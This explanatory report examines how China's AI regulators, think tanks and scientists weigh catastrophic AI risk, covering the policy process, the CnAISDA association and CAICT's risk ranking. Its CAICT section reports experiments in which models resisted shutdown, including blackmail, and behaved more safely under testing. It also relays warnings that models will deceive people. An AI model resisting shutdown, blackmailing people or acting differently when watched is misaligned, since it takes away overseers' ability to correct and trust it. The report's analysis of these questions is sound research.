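# Why Chinese policymakers discount expert warnings about advanced AI

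## Who makes AI policy in China and how to tell whether a risk is taken seriously

China has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI) and governs it through Communist Party directives, ministry regulations and technical standards. Since 2021 its regulators have issued binding rules, mostly about what AI systems show the public, such as recommended news, faked video and chatbot answers. Scientists in China and abroad have meanwhile warned of much more severe harm. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, the Carnegie Endowment analyst Sheehan (2024) describes how Andrew Yao, perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist, joined foreign colleagues in October 2023 in a paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to mass death or human extinction.

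The experts warn of two kinds of catastrophe. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it. Some expect this to follow an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in ability as AI systems improve AI systems. The other is misuse, such as a terrorist group getting a model's help to make a biological weapon. Nothing on that scale has happened, so officials who deal every week with fraud, leaked data and forbidden content have an obvious reason to call such warnings speculative and regulate the harms they can already see. But Chinese officials also write about loss of control in their own documents, sometimes in strong terms, so ignorance of the warnings cannot explain why so few legal duties have followed.

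### Who decides

The Party holds political power and directs state bodies through reporting lines and through Party committees inside them. The State Council, roughly China's cabinet, issues the big development plans. Ministries and agencies below it write almost all the AI regulations, with direction and approval from the leadership. This account comes from Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. He warned that parts of it are informed speculation, because outsiders can barely see the turf wars.

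The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which developed around controlling online speech. It drafts the binding AI rules, runs the register in which companies must file their algorithms and models, and enforces both. Accounts differ on whom it answers to. China Media Project, a research group that studies the Chinese press, places it directly under the Party's propaganda department, while Sheehan describes it as the office of a Party cyberspace commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) helps explain the disagreement by noting that the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, also directs the commission's office and is a deputy head of the propaganda department.

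Several other bodies have a hand in the work:

- The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, has apparently coordinated AI policy across ministries since ChatGPT appeared, though the leadership never announced this role.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry and co-signs the CAC's rules. It supervises the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that also tests models.
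- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and advises the leadership on where the science is going.
- The Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber weaknesses. Its minister, Chen Yixin, called in September 2026 for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).
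- TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the CAC alongside CNCERT, the national team for cyber emergencies. TC260 has a new working group on AI safety.

The science ministry was the first part of the government to write about keeping AI under human control, in a 2021 set of ethical norms from its expert committee. But the ministry did not co-sign the early binding rules, and it has had less to do with domestic regulation since a reorganisation in 2023. The agency with the most power over companies took up the subject later, after starting with censorship. No single body has taken responsibility for catastrophic risk. Asia Society finds that Beijing still has no evaluator with both the technical skill to test frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and the authority to act on the results. It finds much the same gap in Washington.

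### How an idea becomes a rule

The best-known account of the process is the "policy funnel" model in Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). Sheehan built it by tracing each provision of finished regulations back to its origin. In the model, a rule starts with a change in the world, such as a new product or a jump in what the technology can do. Party ideology and Xi's stated priorities then determine whether that change counts as a problem, and what kind. Scholars, journalists, scientists and company lobbyists argue over remedies, and the bureaucracy turns some of their proposals into law-like text. The order is loose, and ideas often return to an earlier stage.

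The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms are an example of the funnel. In 2017 the Party turned against the news apps of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, because software was choosing what people read and the Party feared losing control of the public agenda. That fear led to the core of the rules. While officials were working on them, journalists and academics documented how delivery companies' algorithms pushed riders into dangerous schedules, and the drafters added protections for workers. A campaign against the big internet platforms led them to add a ban on excessive price discrimination. The CAC published a draft in August 2021, and by December three other agencies had co-signed the final text, which gave them a stake in enforcing it.

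Companies can also influence the wording of policy. Officials were worried about "deepfakes", but Tencent popularised the blander term "deep synthesis", which appears in the title of the 2022 regulation.

Xi has a smaller role in making AI policy than outsiders tend to assume. He decided matters of detail on Covid lockdowns and private tutoring, but Sheehan found no sign that he did so for the AI rules up to 2023. Xi set a direction, and nobody could openly contradict him. The top leadership's role may have grown since then. Sheehan told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that the Politburo and the Central Committee, the Party's top bodies, had begun to want a more direct role because they now saw AI as a question of national power.

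The regulations Sheehan analyzed each responded to a technology already in use, namely a news feed, a face-swapping app and a chatbot. A forecast of catastrophe starts among scholars in his policy funnel, with no event to press officials to act. This may help explain why such warnings are discounted, but it is an inference from his model, and no Chinese official has given it as a reason. However, ChatGPT prompted a new regulation within months by showing a leap in ability, before it had done much damage in China, so a convincing demonstration might count for as much as an accident. Senior academics also sit on government advisory bodies in China and carry more weight in policy debates there than company executives do, roughly the reverse of the American pattern.

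### What each kind of text can oblige anyone to do

Chinese statements about AI risk come in many forms, and news reports often treat them alike. The list below ranks them roughly from most to least politically authoritative.

| Text | Usual author | What it can oblige anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | Xi Jinping | Sets priorities that officials may not contradict; creates no legal duty for companies |
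| Party decision | Central Committee | Directs Party and state bodies to prepare policy; reaches companies once an agency acts on it |
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Can bind companies, citizens and the state; some articles only give the state a task |
| Departmental rule | CAC or a ministry, often with co-signers | Binds companies, for instance to file a model or label its output |
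| Mandatory standard (GB) | Standardisation Administration, using committees such as TC260 | Binds companies on technical details within its field |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | The same bodies | Creates no direct duty, but regulators use it to judge compliance |
| Framework | TC260 and CNCERT, under CAC guidance | Nothing; it points to standards that may follow |
| Think-tank report | CAICT and similar institutes | Nothing; it advises |
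| Signed commentary | A scholar or official | Nothing; it gives one person's reading of policy |

A policy statement can carry great political weight without being legally binding. A speech by Xi can redirect every ministry, but a company cannot break it as it could break a labelling rule. Even a law may impose few specific duties. A 2025 amendment added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, the article requires the state to support innovation and strengthen risk prevention and supervision, but sets no detailed duties for companies. Those duties come from departmental rules, which require, for example, that a company offering a chatbot able to sway public opinion file it with the CAC before launch.

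Lower-level documents can carry more force than their labels suggest. A company that ignores a "recommended" standard has to persuade the regulator that it complied with the law in some other way. Non-binding frameworks can also lead to binding rules. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) report that TC260 mapped out the standards needed to carry out its first AI safety framework four months after publishing it. They expect China to turn such guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States does. A non-binding text is therefore useful as a sign of what China may later require, though it does not itself impose a duty.

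Signed commentaries need the most careful reading because they often contain the most striking language. China Daily reported that a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the framework guards humanity's long-term survival, along with national security and social stability. The CAC chose to publish the commentary, but the words were the researcher's own.

### One word for safety and security

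The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety from accidents and security against attackers or political threats. English translators have to choose between "safety" and "security", and their choice can change what readers think a text promises.

In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which Party leaders set economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a new system to supervise AI *anquan*, a word that can mean "safety" or "security". The Party's own English version has "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", which makes a reader in London or San Francisco think of models that slip out of control. Translating the word as "security" would instead suggest hacked systems, stolen data or hostile propaganda.

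The clause's grammar doesn't settle its meaning, so Sheehan looked at the text around it. The clause appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and biological hazards and close to disaster relief, while the decision addresses generative AI's content elsewhere. He concluded that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, something like an industrial disaster or an epidemic. His argument is good, but it doesn't show that they meant loss of control. The call for stronger cybersecurity comes immediately before the AI clause, and an official explainer published afterwards listed jobs, privacy and international norms among AI's risks. Only a later article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, referred more plainly to the dangers of frontier models.

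Other texts use *anquan* differently, to include political risks. A 2025 standard for generative AI lists 31 *anquan* risks, and China Media Project points out that violations of "core socialist values", including harm to national unity, come first. HRIC (2026), the newsletter of the group Human Rights in China, cites research from July 2026 which found that the authorities increasingly build political requirements into such standards. A Chinese company that promises AI *anquan* may be using the word in either sense, or both.

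### Named, ranked, tested, required

Four levels help show how seriously officials take a risk. Officials name a risk when they mention it in a text, and rank it when they give it a priority relative to other risks. They test for it when they, or laboratories working for them, measure whether products pose it. They require action on it when they impose a legal duty with a penalty for noncompliance.

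A health minister who mentions a contaminant in infant formula in a speech has named the risk. If the ministry's plan for the year puts it ahead of misprinted labels, the ministry has ranked it. Once state laboratories buy tins and measure the contaminant, they are testing for it. But a factory doesn't have to stop selling contaminated powder until a regulation sets a limit and inspectors can order a recall.

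The levels need not come in order. Laboratories can test for years while no limit exists, and a limit can be in the rules without anyone enforcing it. The second case is a real possibility in China, where, as Sheehan told Colville, regulators tend to write a lot down and then enforce it selectively.

AI risks already receive different levels of attention in China. CAICT has ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has also invited companies to register models for its 2026 safety assessments, though companies can decline. Binding measures on AI ethics review, in force since March 2026, come closer to the scientists' concern. They require organisations to set up internal ethics committees and can require outside experts to review certain projects, including highly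 autonomous AI for settings where failure endangers people. Legal 500 counts loss of human control among the worries behind them. The measures require a review, but not proof that a model can be shut down.

### Three meanings of "speculative"

An official who calls a risk speculative may mean that the scientists are wrong about how such systems work and the catastrophe cannot happen. Only technical evidence is relevant to that claim, such as experiments testing whether models resist correction. Someone who believed it would have little reason to mention loss of control in official documents, except perhaps a diplomatic one. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks at a British summit in 2023, and Sheehan notes that it may have done so partly to keep its seat in international talks.

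A person can think dangerous AI is unlikely soon and still take the danger seriously. Gao Wen, who briefed the Politburo on AI in 2018, is an example. In 2021 he and his co-authors argued that an intelligence explosion would end in catastrophe unless people prepared countermeasures. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, he described artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most intellectual work, as a distant prospect. Evidence about how fast AI is advancing should sway someone like Gao. If Chinese institutions discount the warnings because they think the danger is distant, they should rank the risk higher as models improve, which anyone can check.

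The third meaning is "not yet governable". Here the official accepts the danger, perhaps even the timing, but sees nothing useful to write into a rule. A regulation needs a test and a threshold, and Sheehan and Singer describe the science of measuring AI risks as immature in China and everywhere else. Chinese policymakers also remember finishing the deep synthesis rules five days before ChatGPT came out and having to start drafting again. They often say they want rules that are "small, fast, flexible". More alarming forecasts would do little to change this position, but better tests might, and so might an agency with the authority to use them. The visible sign of this position would be money and staff going into standards and evaluation while legal duties stay few.

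A government can also believe the scientists and go ahead anyway. Policy advisers in Beijing like to repeat an old Party line that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives the opportunities more weight than the risks, in both words and actions. This trade-off involves no doubt about the science, but from outside it can look the same as the other three, with officials mentioning a risk but not regulating it. When Colville asked what China's top leaders understand about AI's capabilities, Sheehan answered that outsiders do not really know. The best they can do is look at whom the leaders listen to.

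## Chinese scientists' warnings and the safety association they founded

Several of the Chinese scientists who warn of an AI catastrophe hold official posts, so the leadership has almost certainly heard their warnings. Zeng Yi, who works on AI ethics and brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is an outside adviser to the State Council. Andrew Yao, also at Tsinghua, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, and Xi Jinping sent him a public letter praising his work. In February 2025 these three and some colleagues launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they present as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built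 Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association and the people behind it in detail.

### Who has warned, and of what

In July 2023, Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI might wipe out humanity, in the short term as well as the long term. He said nobody had given a superintelligence (an AI that surpasses people at everything) any practical reason to protect humans, and that finding one might take decades. The speech is one of many quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. MIRI compiled the memo to show that China is willing to negotiate, so it had a reason to pick the strongest lines. Zeng also signed two well-known statements in 2023: an open letter asking for a pause in giant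 AI experiments, and a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

In January 2026 Zeng made much the same case to Chinese readers. He spoke to a commentator at People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, for *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), or "Why is the world paying attention to superintelligence?". English excerpts appeared a month later in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). Zeng thinks engineers can handle privacy leaks and disinformation by attacking a model, strengthening its defences and testing it again. He finds it much harder to see how anyone would keep a superintelligence in line with what people want. Developers now train models towards the answers that people rate highly, and he expects this to fail on a superintelligence. He hopes such a system could develop empathy and a moral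 sense of its own, though he calls this an ideal and gives no method for it. He also said it would be better to slow down and work on safety first than to rush into a situation nobody can reverse.

Zeng's account could support an official's view that the danger cannot yet be governed. Regulators have concentrated on the harms he considers manageable, and he has no method for superintelligence that a rule could require.

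Zeng repeated the extinction warning at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026, in nearly the same words he had used at the UN. Guancha reported his remarks under the title *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), his claim that the risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction has always existed. This time he also described a way of losing control that needs no superintelligence. He argued that nobody can build an AI with a mathematical guarantee of safety, so people should never let one make their decisions. In his view, people lose control when they choose to give up their responsibility, and this could start with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision.

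Yao is blunter. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said that humans had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and that this species would eliminate them if they did nothing. A year later he warned that large models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough. He and Xue helped write a 2024 article in the journal *Science* on the danger of "an irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous AI. Xue had already worked on the problem inside the government, as chair of the science ministry's expert committee when it wrote the 2021 ethical norms on keeping AI under human control.

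Zhang Ya-Qin, another senior scientist, was an adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that Britain launched after its 2023 summit. Zeng sat on the report's expert panel.

Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, complains that far more work goes into making AI capable than into making it safe. He wants the two to advance at the same rate and calls this the "AI-45° Law", because a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. His laboratory has acted on the idea. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Logogram, credits the laboratory with much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. But the essay is sceptical about SafeWork-R1, Zhou's main attempt to build safety into a model from the start, because its training looks much like other developers'.

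Some of these scientists have signed joint statements with Western colleagues. Yao is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants had issued three statements by mid-2025 about advanced AI going rogue or falling into malicious hands. Xue signed two of them. In an open letter signed in Oxford in October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists called for coordinated action to keep uncontrolled frontier development from "posing unacceptable risks to humanity". The Chinese signatories accepted the same English description of the danger as their Western colleagues, so the ambiguity of *anquan* does not arise.

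*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* rejects the idea that the three experts it covers (Zhou, Huang Tiejun and Zhang Bo) gave their warnings to reassure foreigners. They made most of their remarks in Chinese, often to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted the remarks abroad. Some experts may still talk about safety to look farsighted, especially if they came to the subject recently and have little of substance to say. Prominent people in China also sometimes repeat a message on instruction, and they avoid contradicting the Party. But they have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not settled, so their remarks on those questions are some guide to what they believe.

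### Where the experts disagree

On 2 December 2026 Gao Wen gave advice very different from Zeng's. Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on the national strategic advisory committee on AI. "Development is paramount," he told the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong, in response to calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic for slower frontier development. He said that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) includes the longer quotation. That article, International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* all relay a single South China Morning Post report, so they are not independent sources.

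The headlines made Gao sound more dismissive than he was. According to Free Press Journal, he would restrict systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Those are much the same systems that worry Zeng and Yao. He would leave other systems unrestricted. His position fits with the 2021 paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that he wrote with Huang Tiejun and others.

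A restriction like Gao's depends on someone recognising a dangerous system before it does harm. Xue Lan, who moderated the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a leading model will cross the limits they have set for it. If Xue is right, the restriction might take effect only after the model had crossed them. A general slowdown would not depend on spotting the dangerous model, but it would also hold back harmless ones, and Gao considers that too great a drawback. The two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone can detect the danger in time, and less about whether it is real.

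Gong Ke, who runs an institute for AI development strategy, came closest to saying that the fear is misplaced. He described AI as an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable natural force. He thought evidence and the market should set its pace, rather than powerful people with interests of their own. He cited civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist, and asked for mandatory reporting of AI incidents. But his comparison supports requiring more than incident reports, because aviation regulators make a manufacturer show that an airliner is safe before it carries passengers. China's ethics reviews don't require developers to prove that people can shut a model down.

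Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), another state-backed laboratory, has supported both caution and speed. He wrote about a machine "superbrain" as early as 2015 and signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Later he said that nobody should blunt a spear for fear it is too sharp, and that the answer is a stronger shield. He expects AGI around 2045. Huang has called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, but he doubted it would happen, and BAAI has produced little safety research.

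He also separates sudden dangers, which people notice at once, from gradual ones, which are hard to measure. His examples are the first atomic bomb and pollution from fertiliser. Sudden dangers should be easier to regulate after they arrive, but that doesn't help if the first disaster is irreversible.

Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research in China and now heads Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, worries more about the systems people already use. In 2022 he said that experts had expected to lose control of robots only when machines came close to human intelligence, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. He meant neural networks whose behavior their makers can't reliably predict or explain. He dismissed the idea of people misusing AI to make weapons and pointed to fraud with faked video as a present danger. He recommends rigorous testing and supervision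 from research through to use. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress such problems.

A chatbot that gives unpredictable answers is out of control in Zhang's sense, but its operator can still switch it off. Yao and Zeng are talking about a system that nobody can stop. A Chinese official who promises to prevent loss of control could mean either, and solving Zhang's problem might not help with Yao's.

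None of these experts has claimed that advanced AI is harmless, but they disagree about how soon the worst dangers will come and how much progress to give up for safety. Their speeches can't show how opinion on these questions is split among the much larger number of researchers working in Chinese laboratories.

### How the association came about

After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, some Chinese experts began to want one for China. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, Max Tegmark, a prominent AI thinker based in the United States, raised the idea, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. A month later, the Third Plenum called for AI *anquan* supervision, which some people took as encouragement. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up rival institutions, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese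 national institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" and later took charge of an institute that does similar work for the Beijing city government.

The rivalry ended with a network, CnAISDA, rather than a single winner. It made its first public appearance at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Its website lists a phone number and address at Tsinghua.

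The China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under the industry ministry, is also a member, though it has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or that the government may want someone in the association to speak for industrial development. By including everyone, the government also avoided choosing between the rivals, and it can still assign regulation of frontier models to another body.

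Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads a security studies centre at Tsinghua, became the association's public champion. She wrote that it was "established with government support" but did not specify which part of the government. Outside analysts guess that it was the National Development and Reform Commission.

### What it does and what it lacks

The association mainly represents China in international talks and advises the government. The table compares it with the British institute, using Singer and colleagues' findings from June 2025.

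| | UK AI Security Institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New government body | Network of existing institutions with an unclear link to the government |
| Staff | More than 100 full-time | No dedicated staff apparent |
| Budget | £50 million a year (about $68 million) | No separate budget apparent |
| Model testing | Tests models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, among other things | None of its own, although some members test models |
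| Main work | Testing, research and international cooperation | International representation and advice to the government |

CnAISDA's lack of staff may matter less than it seems to, because its members have their own researchers. CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already evaluate models. Some of their tests are for output that China considers harmful to its image, and others are for whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Outsiders can't always tell how good these tests are, and CnAISDA does not run a joint testing programme. Nothing suggests that it can make a company hand over a model or delay a release. The gap that the Asia Society found in Beijing in 2026 suggests that the association had not become a national evaluator.

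CnAISDA's stated aims are ambitious. In the document it presented in Paris, the association proposes that scientists and governments agree on red lines and that the world be able to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating. In the English version, it calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans. The Chinese version is weaker because it calls for early warnings about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. With a threshold, a developer would know in advance which test result should make it stop, instead of having to decide after a warning.

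The association's name also differs between the two languages, with safety placed before development in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think this may reflect an effort to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. The website was available only in English when they wrote.

These details support their main conclusion, that the government probably backed the association because it wanted a place in international discussions. No official has said so, but a government that wanted to test its own companies' models would more likely have started by hiring testers than by holding a launch event in Paris. The scientists sincerely wanted an institute that could deal with catastrophic risk, and the government could support it without giving up much because it placed no duties on Chinese companies.

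Fu's own case for the association also posed little challenge to Chinese industry. Many of China's leading developers let anyone download their models, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, has warned that this could become catastrophic as models grow more powerful. Fu argued against him, accepting that open models may be easier to misuse but saying that openness makes problems easier to find. A safety association that took Bengio's side would have had to challenge the way Chinese AI companies work.

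The association's members can point to one concrete result inside China. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed domestic safety commitments modelled on those that foreign and Chinese developers made around the 2024 Seoul summit. An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry published the commitments, which are not legally binding.

### Whether missing public pressure explains the response

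One explanation for the lack of rules is that officials can ignore the scientists without political consequences. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) gives the best support for this explanation. Wang, a human rights researcher, accepts that Chinese experts can offer advice and that citizens can complain online. But since Xi came to power in 2012, the government has crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. There are no independent campaign groups or investigative newspapers to keep pressing a scientist's warning, so a ministry that sets Zeng's advice aside is unlikely to face hard questions in public.

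The government does punish some criticism of AI. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, objected to facial recognition in Beijing's subway and later to a planned national cyber identification system. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, and state media attacked her. Yet Zeng was able to warn in the Party's own newspaper that superintelligence could have catastrophic consequences, probably because Zeng was describing what a future machine might do, while Lao was criticising what the state was already doing. The scientists are therefore free to warn, but nobody outside the state can force officials to respond.

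This explains much about AI policy in general, but less about why catastrophic risks get so few rules. China lacks independent campaigners on every kind of AI harm, yet its regulators have acted against chatbots that make people emotionally dependent. Wang herself says that Beijing can move quickly against products it considers socially harmful. The American campaigns she describes mostly concern near-term harm, such as surveillance, lost jobs, the energy and water that data centres use, and chatbots that manipulate children. If China allowed such groups, they might demand more rules of the kind it already writes. Washington has plenty of campaigners and reporters, yet the Asia Society found a similar lack of an authoritative evaluator there.

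Even under censorship, people in China can draw some attention to harms they have suffered. Complaints about scams and job losses circulate, and reporting on delivery riders helped add worker protections to the 2021 algorithm rules. Superintelligence has not harmed anyone yet, so scientists have to argue that it is dangerous without complaints from victims to support them.

The Chinese public may not be inclined to make it either. Wang cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69 percent of respondents in China said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States. She warns against taking such answers at face value, because censors restrict what people can read about AI. The survey also covered the general public's views on AI as a whole, so it doesn't measure what Chinese scientists think about loss of control.

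A good counterargument is that these scientists don't need campaigners. Western activists often have to win over newspapers and voters before a minister will listen, but Xue already advises the State Council, Zeng sits on a national committee and Fu spent years in the foreign ministry. In April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch in Paris, the Politburo held a study session on AI, and its official summary called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues think the CnAISDA group may have influenced the leadership's thinking. The timing fits, but risk warning and emergency response are also ordinary terms in disaster planning, so the similar wording is weak evidence of influence.

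Xue can explain a danger to the State Council, but he can't impose consequences if it fails to act, and an adviser who attacked the government in public could lose the access that made the advice useful. Western campaigners are freer to embarrass officials but have less chance to brief them. So far the Chinese scientists' access has helped produce an association and may have influenced official language, but it has not led to a requirement to test models for loss of control.

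### Whether officials choose the convenient expert

The other explanation is that Gao also has access to officials. An official who wants rapid growth can listen to both Zeng and Gao, follow Gao, and truthfully say that the policy has expert support. Current policy does look closer to Gao's advice. Singer and colleagues describe the CnAISDA group as a minority within a policy community that cares mostly about development and competitiveness.

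But the order of events casts doubt on this explanation. Long before Gao spoke in Hong Kong, a 2017 state plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. His remark that development is paramount repeats a priority the leadership already had. He may agree with it, or he may have chosen words he knew would be acceptable. Either way, the leadership's preference could influence what experts say in public as much as experts influence the leadership. Much of the advice officials receive is private, so outsiders can't see who persuaded whom.

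In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. Xi gave a similar warning the following month. Leaders seem to have accepted Zeng's description of the danger while keeping a policy that Gao can tolerate.

Even Gao's position would justify stronger rules than China has. He said he would restrict systems that can rewrite their own goals, and the closest existing requirement is the ethics review for some highly autonomous AI. An official who agreed with either Gao or Xue would want to know which models belong in that category, and would need tests that find dangerous systems before release. CnAISDA doesn't run such tests, so the work is left to CAICT and laboratories such as Zhou's.

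## The state think tank that ranked loss of control below data leaks

On 24 November 2025 CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety that ranked the dangers of AGI and more ordinary risks by priority, and gave its reasons. It rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as medium priority, and AGI that becomes self-aware or escapes human control as medium-low. Chinese officials seldom explain in writing why catastrophic risks can wait, so the report is unusually direct evidence of the reasoning, although it comes from a think tank and is not binding.

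AI Safety in China, which summarised the ranking in English, describes CAICT as central to national AI standards, safety testing and company pledges. But CAICT doesn't speak for the whole state. In the same month, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report co-led by Zeng Yi. In it, the committee proposed international emergency procedures for catastrophic risks, including halting the deployment of models. The official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

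The ranking comes from CAICT's November report, which is easy to confuse with a second safety report that CAICT published in January. The second report, *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), or "Blue Book on AI Safety Governance", explains in more detail why AI risks are hard to measure. ChinAI, a newsletter of translations by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, has covered both.

### How the ranking works

CAICT sorts risks into four levels based on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is.

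| Priority | Risks | CAICT's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | Risks that already appear in current systems (no specific examples) | Serious consequences, high likelihood |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low severity, high likelihood, mature technology |
| Medium-low | AGI self-awareness and loss of control | Very high severity, low likelihood in the near term, immature technology |
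| Low | Uses of AI still at the proof-of-concept stage; risks that have not yet threatened the physical world; risks of limited scope even online | Early stage or limited reach |

CAICT did not dismiss loss of control by rating it medium-low. It could have put the risk on the bottom level, since loss of control has not yet threatened the physical world, but it probably rated it higher because the harm would be severe. CAICT also recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Its stated reason for the rating is mainly that the danger is distant, which is the second of the three meanings of "speculative", and it doesn't claim that the catastrophe is impossible.

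However, CAICT ranked only the most remote version of loss of control, the one tied to AGI and self-aware machines. An AI system could do something its operators cannot stop without being conscious or as capable as a person at most work. Zeng's scenario, in which people hand too many decisions to AI agents, requires neither. A reader could accept CAICT's judgement about AGI and still rank loss of control over agents higher.

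CAICT's evidence for self-awareness was also weak. It cited a case of AI agents communicating in a non-human language, but computers routinely exchange data in codes that no person can follow. In the blue book, it used much better evidence about control. It described an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being switched off in 7 of 100 trials, even though researchers had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to avoid a shutdown through blackmail in as many as 84 percent of runs. CAICT also cited research on models that behave more safely during tests than in real use.

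Researchers staged these situations, and a model that resists a shutdown script in a laboratory is very different from one that nobody can stop. But CAICT itself presented the experiments as signs that models become harder to control as they grow more capable.

### How the same doubt can count twice

Ranking risks by expected loss means multiplying the probability of each harm by its size. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that chatbots, which already exist, have a 90 percent chance of leaking data this year, at a cost of 1 billion yuan. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance that somebody builds an AGI this year and, if they do, a 10 percent chance that people lose control of it, at a cost of 10 trillion yuan.

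| Invented figures for one year | Chatbot data leaks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the technology exists | 100% | 1% |
| Chance of harm if it exists | 90% | 10% |
| Overall probability of harm | 90% | 0.1% |
| Cost of the harm | 1 billion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |
| Expected loss | 900 million yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Result if immaturity counts a second time | 900 million yuan | 100 million yuan |

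The expected loss from loss of control is about eleven times that from the leaks. In the last row, an analyst discounts it again because AGI doesn't exist yet, even though the overall probability of 0.1 percent already allows for that. Multiplying by 1 percent a second time cuts the expected loss to 100 million yuan and ranks the leaks first.

CAICT gives low likelihood and immature technology as separate reasons for ranking loss of control low, but for AGI they are largely the same fact. A catastrophe is unlikely soon because nobody has yet built the system that would cause it. CAICT sorts risks into levels and doesn't appear to multiply factors together, so nobody can show that this double counting changed its result.

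Sorting risks by level also understates how much they differ in harm. In the example, losing control does 10,000 times as much harm as a leak, but it sits only a few steps higher on a scale from "relatively low" to "very high". Given that difference in harm, the leaks should rank first if the yearly chance of losing control is below about 1 in 11,000. The label "low" could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, which would lead to opposite rankings.

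Ranking risks by expected loss also has a serious weakness. If the imagined harm is large enough, even a far-fetched scenario outweighs every real one, and officials would spend their time on whichever catastrophe had the largest estimated harm. They also have to consider how much a rule would help. Suppose that, for the same effort, officials could either halve the cost of data leaks or cut the chance of losing control by one hundredth. The first would save 450 million yuan a year and the second 100 million. It would then make sense to put leaks first, without any double counting.

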